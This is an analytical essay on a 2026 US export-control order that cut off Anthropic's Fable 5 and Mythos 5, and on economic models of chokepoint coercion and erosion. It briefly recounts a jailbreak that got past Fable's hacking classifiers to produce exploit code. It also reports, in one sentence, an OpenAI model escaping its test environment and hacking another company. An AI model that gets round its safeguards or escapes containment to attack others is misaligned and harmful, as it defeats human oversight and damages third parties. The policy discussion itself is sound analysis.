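Ten days before the letter, the government had promised a much gentler approach. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary review scheme based on it. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government could choose together.

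The executive order also disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, but the disclaimer applies only to the section on voluntary review. A later clause preserves whatever authority departments already have by law. The order therefore left Commerce's power to send is-informed letters unchanged.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests related to hacking. Anthropic said at launch that no such system could stop every "jailbreak", or way around the safeguards.

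Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, soon found one. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House.

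David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw Fable, and turned to export controls as a reluctant last resort when Anthropic refused. He also said the flaw was serious enough that the model could be used as a cyber weapon. According to HSF Kramer, the letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, which would have put the deadline at about 6:50 p.m. that Friday.

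Anthropic complied but disputed the government's case. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier labs. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic repeated its support for such a power, but wanted it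 to follow a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models identified the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order did not keep this ability from anyone, including China.

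The stated reason also does not fully explain the order's scope. The reported jailbreak got around Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners that Anthropic had chosen. Officials may have been worried about the underlying model however people reached it, but that is hard to reconcile with Rozenshtein's report that the government had no plans to control comparable models.

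Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the June order. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, in a dispute over its refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous killing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But the complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the government settled within three weeks. Hostility may have made officials act faster, but the evidence does not show that it caused the order.

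### Why the government lifted the order

Access came back in two stages. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, but Fable stayed offline. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter's terms, which lifted the licence requirement for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune reported that there were more than 100 of these organizations, all US-based companies or federal agencies.

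The government lifted the remaining controls on the evening of Tuesday 30 June (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and customers regained access the next day.

By then Anthropic had done two things for the government. First, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is not obvious why the order was necessary.

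The second was a set of commitments. Anthropic promised to give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The commitments resemble the voluntary scheme in the 2 June executive order, but Anthropic made them just after learning what could happen if its relations with the government went badly. It might have agreed to much of this anyway, since it had been testing models with the government for nearly two years.

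Lutnick did not specifically mention either item in his public explanation. In a post on X quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen American leadership in AI. The word "approve" is strange because the President had disclaimed mandatory licensing four weeks earlier.

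Relations between Anthropic and the government had also improved by then. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Trump, after meeting Anthropic's leaders at the G7 summit in mid-June, said the company was no longer a national security threat. Rozenshtein had expected both sides to want a quick settlement. He thought the government would want one because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI.

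We cannot tell how much each of these contributed, because the fix and the commitments came together and both parties that explained the outcome had reasons to present it as cooperation. The new classifier seems a weak reason by itself if other models could do the same things. The commitments seem a stronger reason, because they gave officials a say before the next release and a way to end the dispute without admitting that they had overreacted. Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic mentioned a concession by any foreign government.

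### Later rules and requests

The government soon influenced another release without an order. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June an unnamed developer, presumably OpenAI, said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Compliance was voluntary, but HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary such cooperation can be when the alternative might be an export-control letter just before the launch.

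Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, describes the result as a licensing regime that the government officially denies having, and says officials are apparently making up the rules as they go. Kahn also cites a Financial Times report that the government and the leading labs were working on voluntary cybersecurity standards. A lab that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release.

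Members of Congress proposed several related bills, but none would clearly settle whether the government can bar foreigners from a hosted model. The Cloud Security Act, introduced on 26 June, would let cloud providers report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026), its sponsors were concerned about Chinese companies renting chips they could not legally buy.

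In July, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked another company, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as reported in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency require labs to install a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to a CyberScoop opinion piece that opposes it. The switch is meant to stop runaway AI agents, but it could presumably be used for other purposes. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in late August the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill, was still waiting for a committee to take it up.

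The Commerce Department's interim rule on remote access to chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November. It applies to data centres anywhere that supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will do this. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department considers diversion likely. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this last requirement.

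This legal method differs from the one used in June. The department could attach conditions to the chips inside a distant computer, so it did not have to claim that renting the computer is itself an export. Chips are shipped as physical goods, and export law plainly covers them. The prompts a customer sends to Claude give the government no similar basis for control unless it can trace the service back to controlled hardware.

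The changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern chips and computing power, not foreigners' use of hosted models. One change removes a possible tool by formally deleting the export-control list's category for model weights, which the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created. The department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could put models in a temporary category for items not yet on the list and publish the technical thresholds at which models concern it. That would at least tell labs in advance which models might need a licence.

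No second order like the one in June appears to have become public by early December 2026. Because is-informed letters are confidential, this is weaker evidence that none was issued than it would be for an ordinary regulation. The June letter became public because Anthropic announced it, and a lab that received one before a launch could delay the launch and say little.

### An exclusion without a demand

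The June order used the chokepoint effect by denying people access to a hosted service. It is much harder to call it coercion of other countries. Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic, and the known conditions for lifting the order concerned Anthropic's safeguards and its cooperation with American agencies. No public account mentions a demand on a foreign government. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit no more than five days after the shutdown. That would have been a convenient time to make such a demand, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive.

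Officials could have made a demand in private, but coercion works only if the target knows how to end the pressure, and there was apparently nothing Berlin or Tokyo could have done to get Fable back. Iran, by contrast, could offer concessions on its nuclear programme in return for relief from the SWIFT ban. If anyone was the target of coercion in June 2026, it was Anthropic, which officials had told to fix its model or withdraw it. In Farrell and Newman's cases, the state puts pressure on a hub's operator in order to reach somebody else. Here the pressure seems to have stopped at the operator, and foreign users suffered as a side effect.

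The order left Anthropic's other models and all of its rivals' models available. It cut off Americans too, so for the first two weeks it gave American businesses no advantage over foreign ones.

On 26 June, more than 100 American organizations regained access to Mythos, and their foreign employees could use it too. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Access now depended on the nationality of the organization rather than the person. A French engineer could use Mythos to look for flaws in her employer's systems if she worked at an approved American bank, but not if she worked at a French one. This second stage was short and concerned only a specialist model, but it was closer to weaponized interdependence than the shutdown was, because the government was now choosing who could use the hub.

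On 5 June, the US government issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. *The Mythos Recall* points out that a week later the government compelled Anthropic to disable Mythos for US allies, many of which were already using it to look for weaknesses in critical systems.

The November chip rule comes closer to threatening other governments. In it, the Commerce Department says it will monitor for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. A government in Southeast Asia can therefore tell what the United States wants and what might happen if it refuses. However, this leverage comes from chips rather than access to models.

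### What had changed since 2019

Farrell and Newman found an institutional gap in the US government's power over internet companies, but that gap no longer protects foreign users of hosted AI models. A leading lab withdrew its best models the same evening it received a letter from a single department. Each letter binds only the company that receives it, but the procedure would not stop the department from writing to every American lab at once.

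Most of the legal authority already existed before 2026. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act the year before the 2019 article came out, and the department already knew how to use is-informed letters to restrict chip sales. The department changed its view of whether remote access counts as an export, without a new statute or even a public rule. Some of the missing capacity that Farrell and Newman described may therefore have depended on how officials chose to read their powers. A future administration could return to the older reading just as easily.

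Courts could also limit how long a cutoff lasts. Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the order a week later. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing. A company that receives such a letter more or less has to comply before it can challenge it, so a weak legal basis hardly matters when a cutoff lasts 18 days, though it would matter a great deal if the cutoff lasted a year. The SWIFT ban on Iranian banks lasted more than three years before the nuclear agreement ended it, and a government that wanted to bargain with AI access for that long would need an order that could survive a court challenge.

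The government's legal position is stronger against a few named adversaries, because both the military-intelligence regulation and the sanctions on Russian cloud users are designed for particular countries. The June order was new because it applied to everyone else as well. Financial sanctions already gave Washington some ability to exclude its enemies from online services, but suddenly excluding allies from a commercial product had no real precedent.

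The remaining gap was that Anthropic could not sort its users by country in June. Banks already check their customers against sanctions lists, so a regulator can order them to refuse one country's business and accept another's. HSF Kramer reports that during the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality.

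## Why using a chokepoint can weaken it

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its foreign customers learned that they could lose a frontier model overnight. Farrell and Newman would expect some of them to look for alternatives. In the conclusion of their 2019 article, they argue that states stay in a network only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and coercion adds to the drawbacks. The more a state exploits a hub, the more reason others have to leave it, build their own or find a way to retaliate.

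Farrell and Newman's examples come mostly from adversaries. The US decision to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from global supply chains seems to have made China's government rethink its reliance on foreign chips. In 2014, amid Western threats to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said that more and more countries wanted to depend less on the dollar, and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Putin had an obvious interest in saying so. Farrell and Newman thought reactions like these might weaken networks bit by bit over the long term.

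US allies could weaken a chokepoint faster than adversaries could. Farrell and Newman credit Drezner with the idea that the most plausible route to rapid change is the defection of allies who decide that Washington is abusing its position against their core interests. These allies rely on the networks far more heavily than China or Russia does. Western European countries also control some of the key nodes, or could credibly build alternatives. SWIFT, for example, has its headquarters in Belgium. If an ally leaves, the network may therefore lose part of its hub as well as that ally's business.

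In 2019 there were only early signs that using a chokepoint could weaken it. European policymakers were exploring ways to finance trade outside the American system, but Farrell and Newman expected little practical effect in the short term. European governments still gained more from the system than they lost, and businesses that profit from a centralized network tend to resist leaving it. Farrell and Newman therefore end their article by warning of "slow erosion" rather than collapse. They do not estimate how much leverage a state loses when others begin to leave.

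### A model of threats and alternatives

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) have since turned this argument into a formal model, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Its simplest version has one dominant state, the hegemon, and many identical smaller countries. Banks in each small country combine financial services from the hegemon with imperfect substitutes from a domestic supplier.

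Each government first sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms, such as a tax on the hegemon's services or a subsidy for domestic ones, and cannot change them later. The hegemon then tells every foreign bank to meet its demands or lose access to its services. Finally, each bank decides whether to comply and does business with the services it still has. The order matters because a country cannot quickly replace a financial system it has lost, so it has to prepare any protection in advance.

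A bank accepts the offer if

V − T ≥ V°

Here V is what the bank earns with access to the hegemon's services, after any changes the hegemon requires in how the bank does business. T is the payment the hegemon demands on top of those changes, and V° is what the bank earns if it refuses and uses only domestic services. Economists call V the inside option and V° the outside option. In the model, T can also represent political concessions that leave the target worse off.

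Suppose a bank earns 100 with access and 60 without it. The hegemon can demand up to 40. If it demanded 45, the bank would keep only 55 and would do better by refusing. The hegemon's power is therefore the gap between what the bank earns with access before any demands (V) and what it earns without access (V°). *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the threat to withhold ASML's machines from China, which is powerful only to the extent that China cannot buy or make a close substitute.

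The hegemon wants this gap to be wide, so it benefits from good services of its own and poor alternatives elsewhere. The bank's government cares about V° instead. If the hegemon always takes the whole gap, the bank ends up with V° whether or not it complies, so raising V° is the only way to make it better off.

Economies of scale increase both the benefits and the danger. Clayton and colleagues assume that the hegemon's financial services become more productive as more banks around the world use them, which is a good reason for everyone to share one system. Domestic services also improve with use, but they get little use while everyone relies on the hegemon's. Wider use of the hegemon's services therefore raises V and lowers V°. A country can become dependent this way just by buying the better product, although in the model the hegemon also adds to the dependence by steering banks away from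 their domestic suppliers.

Suppose that governments anticipate this coercion and one of them bans the hegemon's services. All the business goes to the domestic supplier, which improves enough for the bank to earn 70. That is much less than 100, but more than the 60 the bank would have kept under coercion, so the ban is worthwhile. Every government reasons the same way, and the basic model ends in full separation. The hegemon has no power left because nobody uses its services, and every small country is worse off than it would have been in a world without coercion.

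One country's exit also encourages the next. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), presenting an earlier version of the model, call this a "doom loop". When a country taxes the hegemon's system, the country's firms shift toward the domestic one. Keeping them would use up some of the hegemon's power, so it allows part of the shift. With fewer users, its system is less attractive to everyone else, and other countries start to shift as well.

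Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that full separation is an extreme result. In the example, it depends on the domestic supplier improving with use. Without that improvement, the bank earns 60 with or without the ban, so the government has no reason to act. Similarly, in the general version of the model, when firms' choices affect neither prices nor one another's productivity, the best defence against coercion is to do nothing. Full separation also depends on the hegemon taking everything. A bank that expected to give up only 20 would keep 80 and stay, so a hegemon in this model can gain by credibly limiting its demands.

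### Expecting a cutoff and living through one

In the model, nobody gets cut off, because banks either comply or have already left. The hegemon loses power because governments expect coercion, not because they have experienced it. Using the chokepoint therefore weakens it only if doing so changes what others expect. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) similarly argue that the possibility of the United States denying access to GPS was enough for Europe to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

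The June order probably changed expectations. Before it, a foreign government could assume that the United States had neither the legal power nor the desire to switch off a commercial AI model in allied countries. But the theoretical model does not quite cover this case, because the order came without any demand that a foreign government could have met. A country that expects extortion knows it will lose the gains from access even if it complies, whereas one that fears an arbitrary cutoff keeps all the gains until a cutoff happens.

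That difference greatly affects the sensible response. Suppose the bank that earns 100 with access and 60 without it faces a 5 percent chance each year of a cutoff that lasts the whole year. It would earn an average of 98 a year by staying and 70 by leaving for good, so it should stay. It should also be willing to pay up to 1 a year for a backup that let it earn 80 during a cutoff, because the backup would save it 20 in one year out of twenty. Fear of arbitrary cutoffs should therefore produce more hedging than exit, at least while the risk looks small.

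Hedging still weakens the chokepoint. With the backup in place, the most anyone could demand from the bank falls from 40 to 20. The bank uses the hegemon's services just as much as before, so a government that judged its leverage by market share would not notice the change.

There is some direct evidence that targets respond to pressure by investing. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) describe using language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. They found that Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by increasing their domestic research and development. The increase shows that the firms wanted a substitute, but doesn't establish whether they got one.

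### Why a small rival matters so much

Clayton and colleagues argue that a target has almost nowhere else to go when a country controls 95 percent of an input, but has meaningful options when that share is 85 percent. They think a rival with only 10 percent of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. American policymakers often take comfort in the dollar's large lead over any alternative, which Clayton and colleagues think confuses market share with power.

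A standard formula shows why. Suppose a buyer combines similar but not identical inputs from several suppliers, and let e be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily it swaps one for another. If e is 3, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's relative price cuts its relative sales by about 3 percent. The model assumes that e is the same at every level of use, hence the name "constant elasticity of substitution". If the buyer loses suppliers that account for a share s of its spending, the cost of getting the same useful output from the rest is multiplied by

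(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

When s is 0.95 and e is 3, this is 1/√0.05, or about 4.5. The table gives more cases. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI.

| Share of spending lost | Cost multiplied by, if e = 3 | Cost multiplied by, if e = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 85 percent | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 50 percent | 1.4 | 1.1 |

When e is 3, a fall in the controlled share from 95 to 85 percent cuts the added cost of a cutoff from about 350 percent to about 160 percent. A fall from 60 to 50 percent cuts it only from 58 percent to 41. The effect is larger at high shares because the buyer has to rely on the supply that remains after a cutoff, and going from 95 to 85 percent triples that supply, from 5 percent to 15.

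The elasticity, e, can matter as much as market share. A supplier with 85 percent of a market where e is 3 can do more damage than one with 95 percent of a market where e is 6. The rival also does not gain the power that the hegemon loses. If a new Chinese supplier receives 10 percent of a country's spending and e is 3, losing that supplier would raise the country's costs by only about 5 percent.

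These multipliers apply only to the input itself. If a firm spends 2 percent of its budget on AI and keeps it at that share, a multiplier of 4.5 raises its total costs by about 3 percent, which would hurt the firm but is unlikely to ruin it. In *Geoeconomics*, Maggiori (2026) gives a simplified measure of power as the product of three things: how much the target spends on the input, how hard the input is to replace, and a term that grows steeply with the share the hegemon controls. Even a near-monopoly therefore gives the hegemon little power if the target spends little on the input. The power that comes from controlling AI should grow as firms spend more on it.

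The formula in the table is also part of the power measure that Clayton and colleagues estimate from 2019 trade data. The formula covers only a country's basket of foreign inputs, while the full measure also includes the country's ability to fall back on domestic ones. They use an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for everything else. They define power as the percentage of profits, measured in logarithms, that firms would lose after adjusting their purchases as well as they could. The measure therefore describes the medium run, and losses in the first weeks of a cutoff could be much larger.

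In the average country, finance accounts for about 5 percent of spending on inputs, and 17 percent of that goes abroad. With these averages, a hegemon whose share of foreign financial services fell from 90 to 80 percent would lose about a third of its financial power by the full measure. Clayton and colleagues call this loss "enormous", which seems a little strong, but it is about three times a proportional loss. The earliest losses of share reduce power the most. If a rival's share rose from 1 to 10 percent, the hegemon would lose more than half its financial power.

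Their example from actual data is Russia, which prepared for sanctions after its 2014 invasion of Crimea. The share of Russia's imported financial services that came from the American-led coalition fell from about 93 to 84 percent, and they estimate that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. But Russia also cut its overall spending on foreign financial services, and the falling share alone would have reduced the coalition's power by only about a third. The data are also poor. One series shows the coalition's share as roughly stable, and they say the evidence is not conclusive.

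The estimates also support Farrell and Newman's worry about allies. The United States alone supplies an average of 22 percent of the financial services that countries buy from abroad, while the coalition, which includes the euro area, Britain and Japan, supplies 78 percent. By the simplified measure, the coalition has about six times as much financial power as the United States alone. Washington would therefore lose most of this leverage if its allies stopped cooperating, even if American banks kept all their customers.

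### How well AI fits the model

Clayton and colleagues think AI is one of the technologies whose economies of scale create this kind of dependence. The main doubt is that customers of an AI model, unlike banks on SWIFT, gain little from one another's use of it. This difference matters less because, in an appendix to their paper, they derive full separation without any network effect, in a version where countries specialize. Each country divides its resources between home production and a more specialized process that needs the hegemon's input. If the hegemon will take all the gains from specializing, the country puts everything into home production. A government might make a similar choice about whether its engineers should build applications on American models or work on models of their own.

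Other features of AI fit the theoretical model less well, starting with how fast quality changes. The theoretical model assumes one round of preparation followed by one round of threats, with technology fixed except for the effects of scale. But according to estimates collected by Woodward and Rogoyski, the compute needed for an AI model to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. An AI model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. Meanwhile, the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's AI model.

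A single subsidy before the threat is therefore not enough. A country that matched Fable 5 would have an outdated model within a year or so and would have to pay again, probably more. Each new release raises V again for network defenders, but for customers with undemanding work, such as summarizing insurance claims, V levels off while free or cheap models keep raising V°. The leverage over those customers disappears even if nobody ever threatens them.

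This makes the erosion claim harder to test. If American leverage over ordinary users shrinks in the years after June 2026, the order may have had little to do with it. Stronger evidence that the cutoff mattered would be customers or governments switching sooner than falling prices and better alternatives would have led them to, or choosing an alternative that is worse or more expensive than what they had.

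Customers can also download a substitute after a cutoff, while a country in the model has to build one beforehand. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed its hacking abilities. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

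On a harder test, which involved exploiting 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers such as Chrome, the downloadable model never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what code runs. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41, but the testers had turned off those models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. The downloadable model is therefore a passable substitute for only some of this work. A single elasticity for "AI" would hide this difference, and a government has the most leverage over the people who cannot find a substitute.

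Easy downloading reduces what the hegemon can demand, because V° is higher from the start. It also reduces the need for governments to spend money in advance, so we might see less separation than the model predicts, even though the hegemon has less leverage. However, a model as large as Kimi K3 needs a lot of hardware. Just storing its 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold.

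Running the substitute becomes a problem if everyone needs it at once. The power estimates assume that the target is small enough to buy more from the remaining suppliers without raising their prices. That is reasonable if the hegemon cuts off Colombia, but much less so if it cuts off every foreigner on the same evening, as the June order did for two models. If the order had covered all the American labs, customers around the world would have bid up prices at the few data centres outside American control. The formula would then understate the damage in the first months, though the high prices would give investors a strong reason to build more data centres.

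The hegemon's own losses also look different from those in the model, where its system becomes less useful to the remaining users as others leave. An AI lab's foreign customers matter mainly because they help pay for the next training run. If enough of them left, the lab would have to spend less, charge its American customers more or find the money elsewhere, and its lead could shrink. A rival that gained those customers would have more to spend. This could produce something like the doom loop without any network effect.

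For now, labs rely heavily on investors as well as customers. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the labs as commercially fragile because they depend on the market's continued confidence. Losing foreign sales might therefore hurt a lab very quickly if investors concluded that its market had shrunk to one country. It might also do hardly any harm for several years, if investors were willing to cover the lost revenue. The harm is plausible, but its size depends on how much of each lab's revenue comes from abroad and how investors would react to losing it.

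The model also fits frontier AI poorly because it assumes that small countries are identical and that each has a domestic alternative to improve. Very few countries could train a frontier model at a price they would consider paying. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, not including the cost of researchers, and needs up to 180 megawatts of power. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) calls the resulting situation the "N-2 problem": if sovereignty means being able to build the technology yourself, every state except the United States and China depends on one or both of them.

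Spending on national AI programmes does not necessarily reduce that dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 percent of the national projects tracked had at least one foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners were American. The United Arab Emirates and Japan accounted for more than two thirds of the investment that governments had disclosed. A national data centre full of American chips is safer than an American cloud, but the country still depends on the United States for the next generation of chips.

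This inequality works against the erosion claim, because a state can have strong reasons to leave but no means of doing so. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, argues that durable economic power tends to entrench itself. The model allows for this, since the hegemon uses its power partly to keep alternatives small. Whether that power erodes or becomes entrenched probably depends on how much time the target has. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists switching costs, inventories and the time needed to build new capacity among the factors that determine a chokepoint's strength. Switching costs and building times favour the hegemon at first, but protect it less the longer a dispute lasts. Inventories help the buyer by softening a cutoff until they run out, but nobody can stockpile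 access to a hosted model.

A country that cannot build a frontier model can still improve its outside option. It can keep an open-weight model ready on machines it controls, make sure its important systems work with more than one supplier, or share the cost of a larger project with its neighbours. The cheapest of these measures may hardly change how much the country buys from American labs in an ordinary year.

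## What earlier chokepoints show about erosion

The June 2026 order is too recent to show how much leverage a state keeps once its customers have had years to find substitutes. Earlier restrictions on payments, rare earths, satellites and chips give a better idea, though in each case some of the change would have happened anyway.

| Episode | What the state restricted | Main target | Substitute | Time it took | Leverage left |
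|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Iran, 2012 and 2018 | Bank messaging and dollar payments | Iranian banks and firms that dealt with them | A European trade channel | Never worked at scale | Most of it |
| Sanctions on Russia, 2022 | Bank messaging and dollar payments | Russian banks | Payment in yuan and roubles | About a year for trade with China | Less over Russia, nearly as much over others |
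| Chinese rare-earth limits, 2010 | Exports of the metals | Japan, and other buyers through quotas | Australian ore and products that use less | Months for stopgaps, over a decade for a supply chain | Enough to use again in 2025 |
| Chinese rare-earth controls, 2025 | Heavy rare earths and magnets | All foreign buyers | New refineries and magnet plants | Unfinished | A great deal |
| US satellite rules, 1999 | Satellites and their parts | China, with delays for other buyers | European satellites sold as free of US-controlled parts | Three years to market one, six to launch one | Unclear, but US market share had recovered by 2013 |
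| US chip controls, from 2018 | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Chinese companies | Chinese chips | Three years for a phone chip, longer for AI chips | Large for the most advanced chips |

### Paying without the dollar

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT, and Russian companies soon found other ways to pay. Re: Russia, a site that analyses Russian politics and economics, reports central-bank figures showing that the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports rose from under 1 percent to 16 percent in 2022. Its share of payments for imports rose from 4 percent to about 23 percent in the year to early 2023.

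Part of this shift could reflect Russia buying more from China after Western suppliers left. But Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025), in *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions*, examined individual import transactions and found that the yuan also spread as a "vehicle currency", one that belongs to neither trading partner. Its use in this role rose by 11 percentage points over 2022 and 2023, while its total share of import invoices rose by 33 points. They link the change partly to fear of secondary sanctions, which punish third parties for dealing with the target, and to China's arrangements for lending yuan to other central banks.

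Switching the currency of one country's trade is much easier than replacing SWIFT. The obvious candidate to replace it is China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which settles payments in yuan. In August 2021 CIPS handled an average of 317 billion yuan a day, up from about 190 billion a year earlier, according to Editorji's *Will China extend financial olive branch to Russia*. By May 2026 the average had reached 674 billion, according to FXC Intelligence (2026), a payments research firm. Daily volume therefore grew 67 percent in the year to August 2021, before the sanctions, and about 17 percent a year after that. Growth usually slows as a system gets bigger, so the sanctions may still have helped, but the figures do not show a surge that began with Russia's exclusion.

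Crises produce short bursts of CIPS use. In March 2026, after American attacks on Iran, the daily average reached 920 billion yuan, but two months later it had lost most of that gain. FXC Intelligence mentions reports that Iran wanted large tolls, paid in yuan, for passage through the Strait of Hormuz. In June the yuan still accounted for less than 3 percent of SWIFT payments, against 51 percent for the dollar. These shares exclude payments that avoid SWIFT altogether, which would interest a sanctioned bank most. However, many CIPS transactions still use SWIFT for messaging, though Business Standard notes that this dependence falls as more banks join CIPS directly.

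Iran had fewer options than Russia, even when European governments wanted to help. After the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to let European firms trade with Iran without dollar payments. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods, before its owners wound it up in 2023. European companies stood to lose far more business in the United States than they could gain in Iran, and no government could make them take the risk. In 2019, Farrell and Newman correctly expected such efforts to have little practical effect in the short term.

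The two cases suggest that a target can reduce its own exposure without much reducing anyone else's. Clayton and colleagues estimated that Western financial power over Russia perhaps halved between the annexation of Crimea and 2019. But a bank in Brazil or Indonesia still has nearly as much to lose from exclusion as it did before 2022.

### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals with unusual magnetic and chemical properties. In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and shipments of rare earths from China to Japan fell sharply. Chinese officials denied imposing an embargo. The political scientist Iain Johnston has questioned whether there was one, because Japanese customs data show no obvious pattern. Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, who interviewed Japanese officials, traders and manufacturers,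 think there was, but they found that Japan adjusted well enough to avoid most of the harm.

They explain that a supplier's dominance is a poor guide to the cost of an embargo unless one also considers how the market can adjust. The rare-earth trade is so small that one modest ship carrying some smuggled material could meet a substantial part of Japan's normal demand. Manufacturers also had stocks. Santoku held a year's supply of recyclable waste from magnet grinding, and its customers asked it to build this up to two years' supply instead of using it, evidently because they feared the next shortage more than the current one. Other firms learned to make magnets with less dysprosium, one of the scarcer metals.

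China ended the embargo once Japan returned the boat's captain, so it may have achieved its immediate aim, but it did not change the status of the islands. According to RUSI's *Japan’s Responses to China’s Supply Chain Dominance*, the ban lasted only two months.

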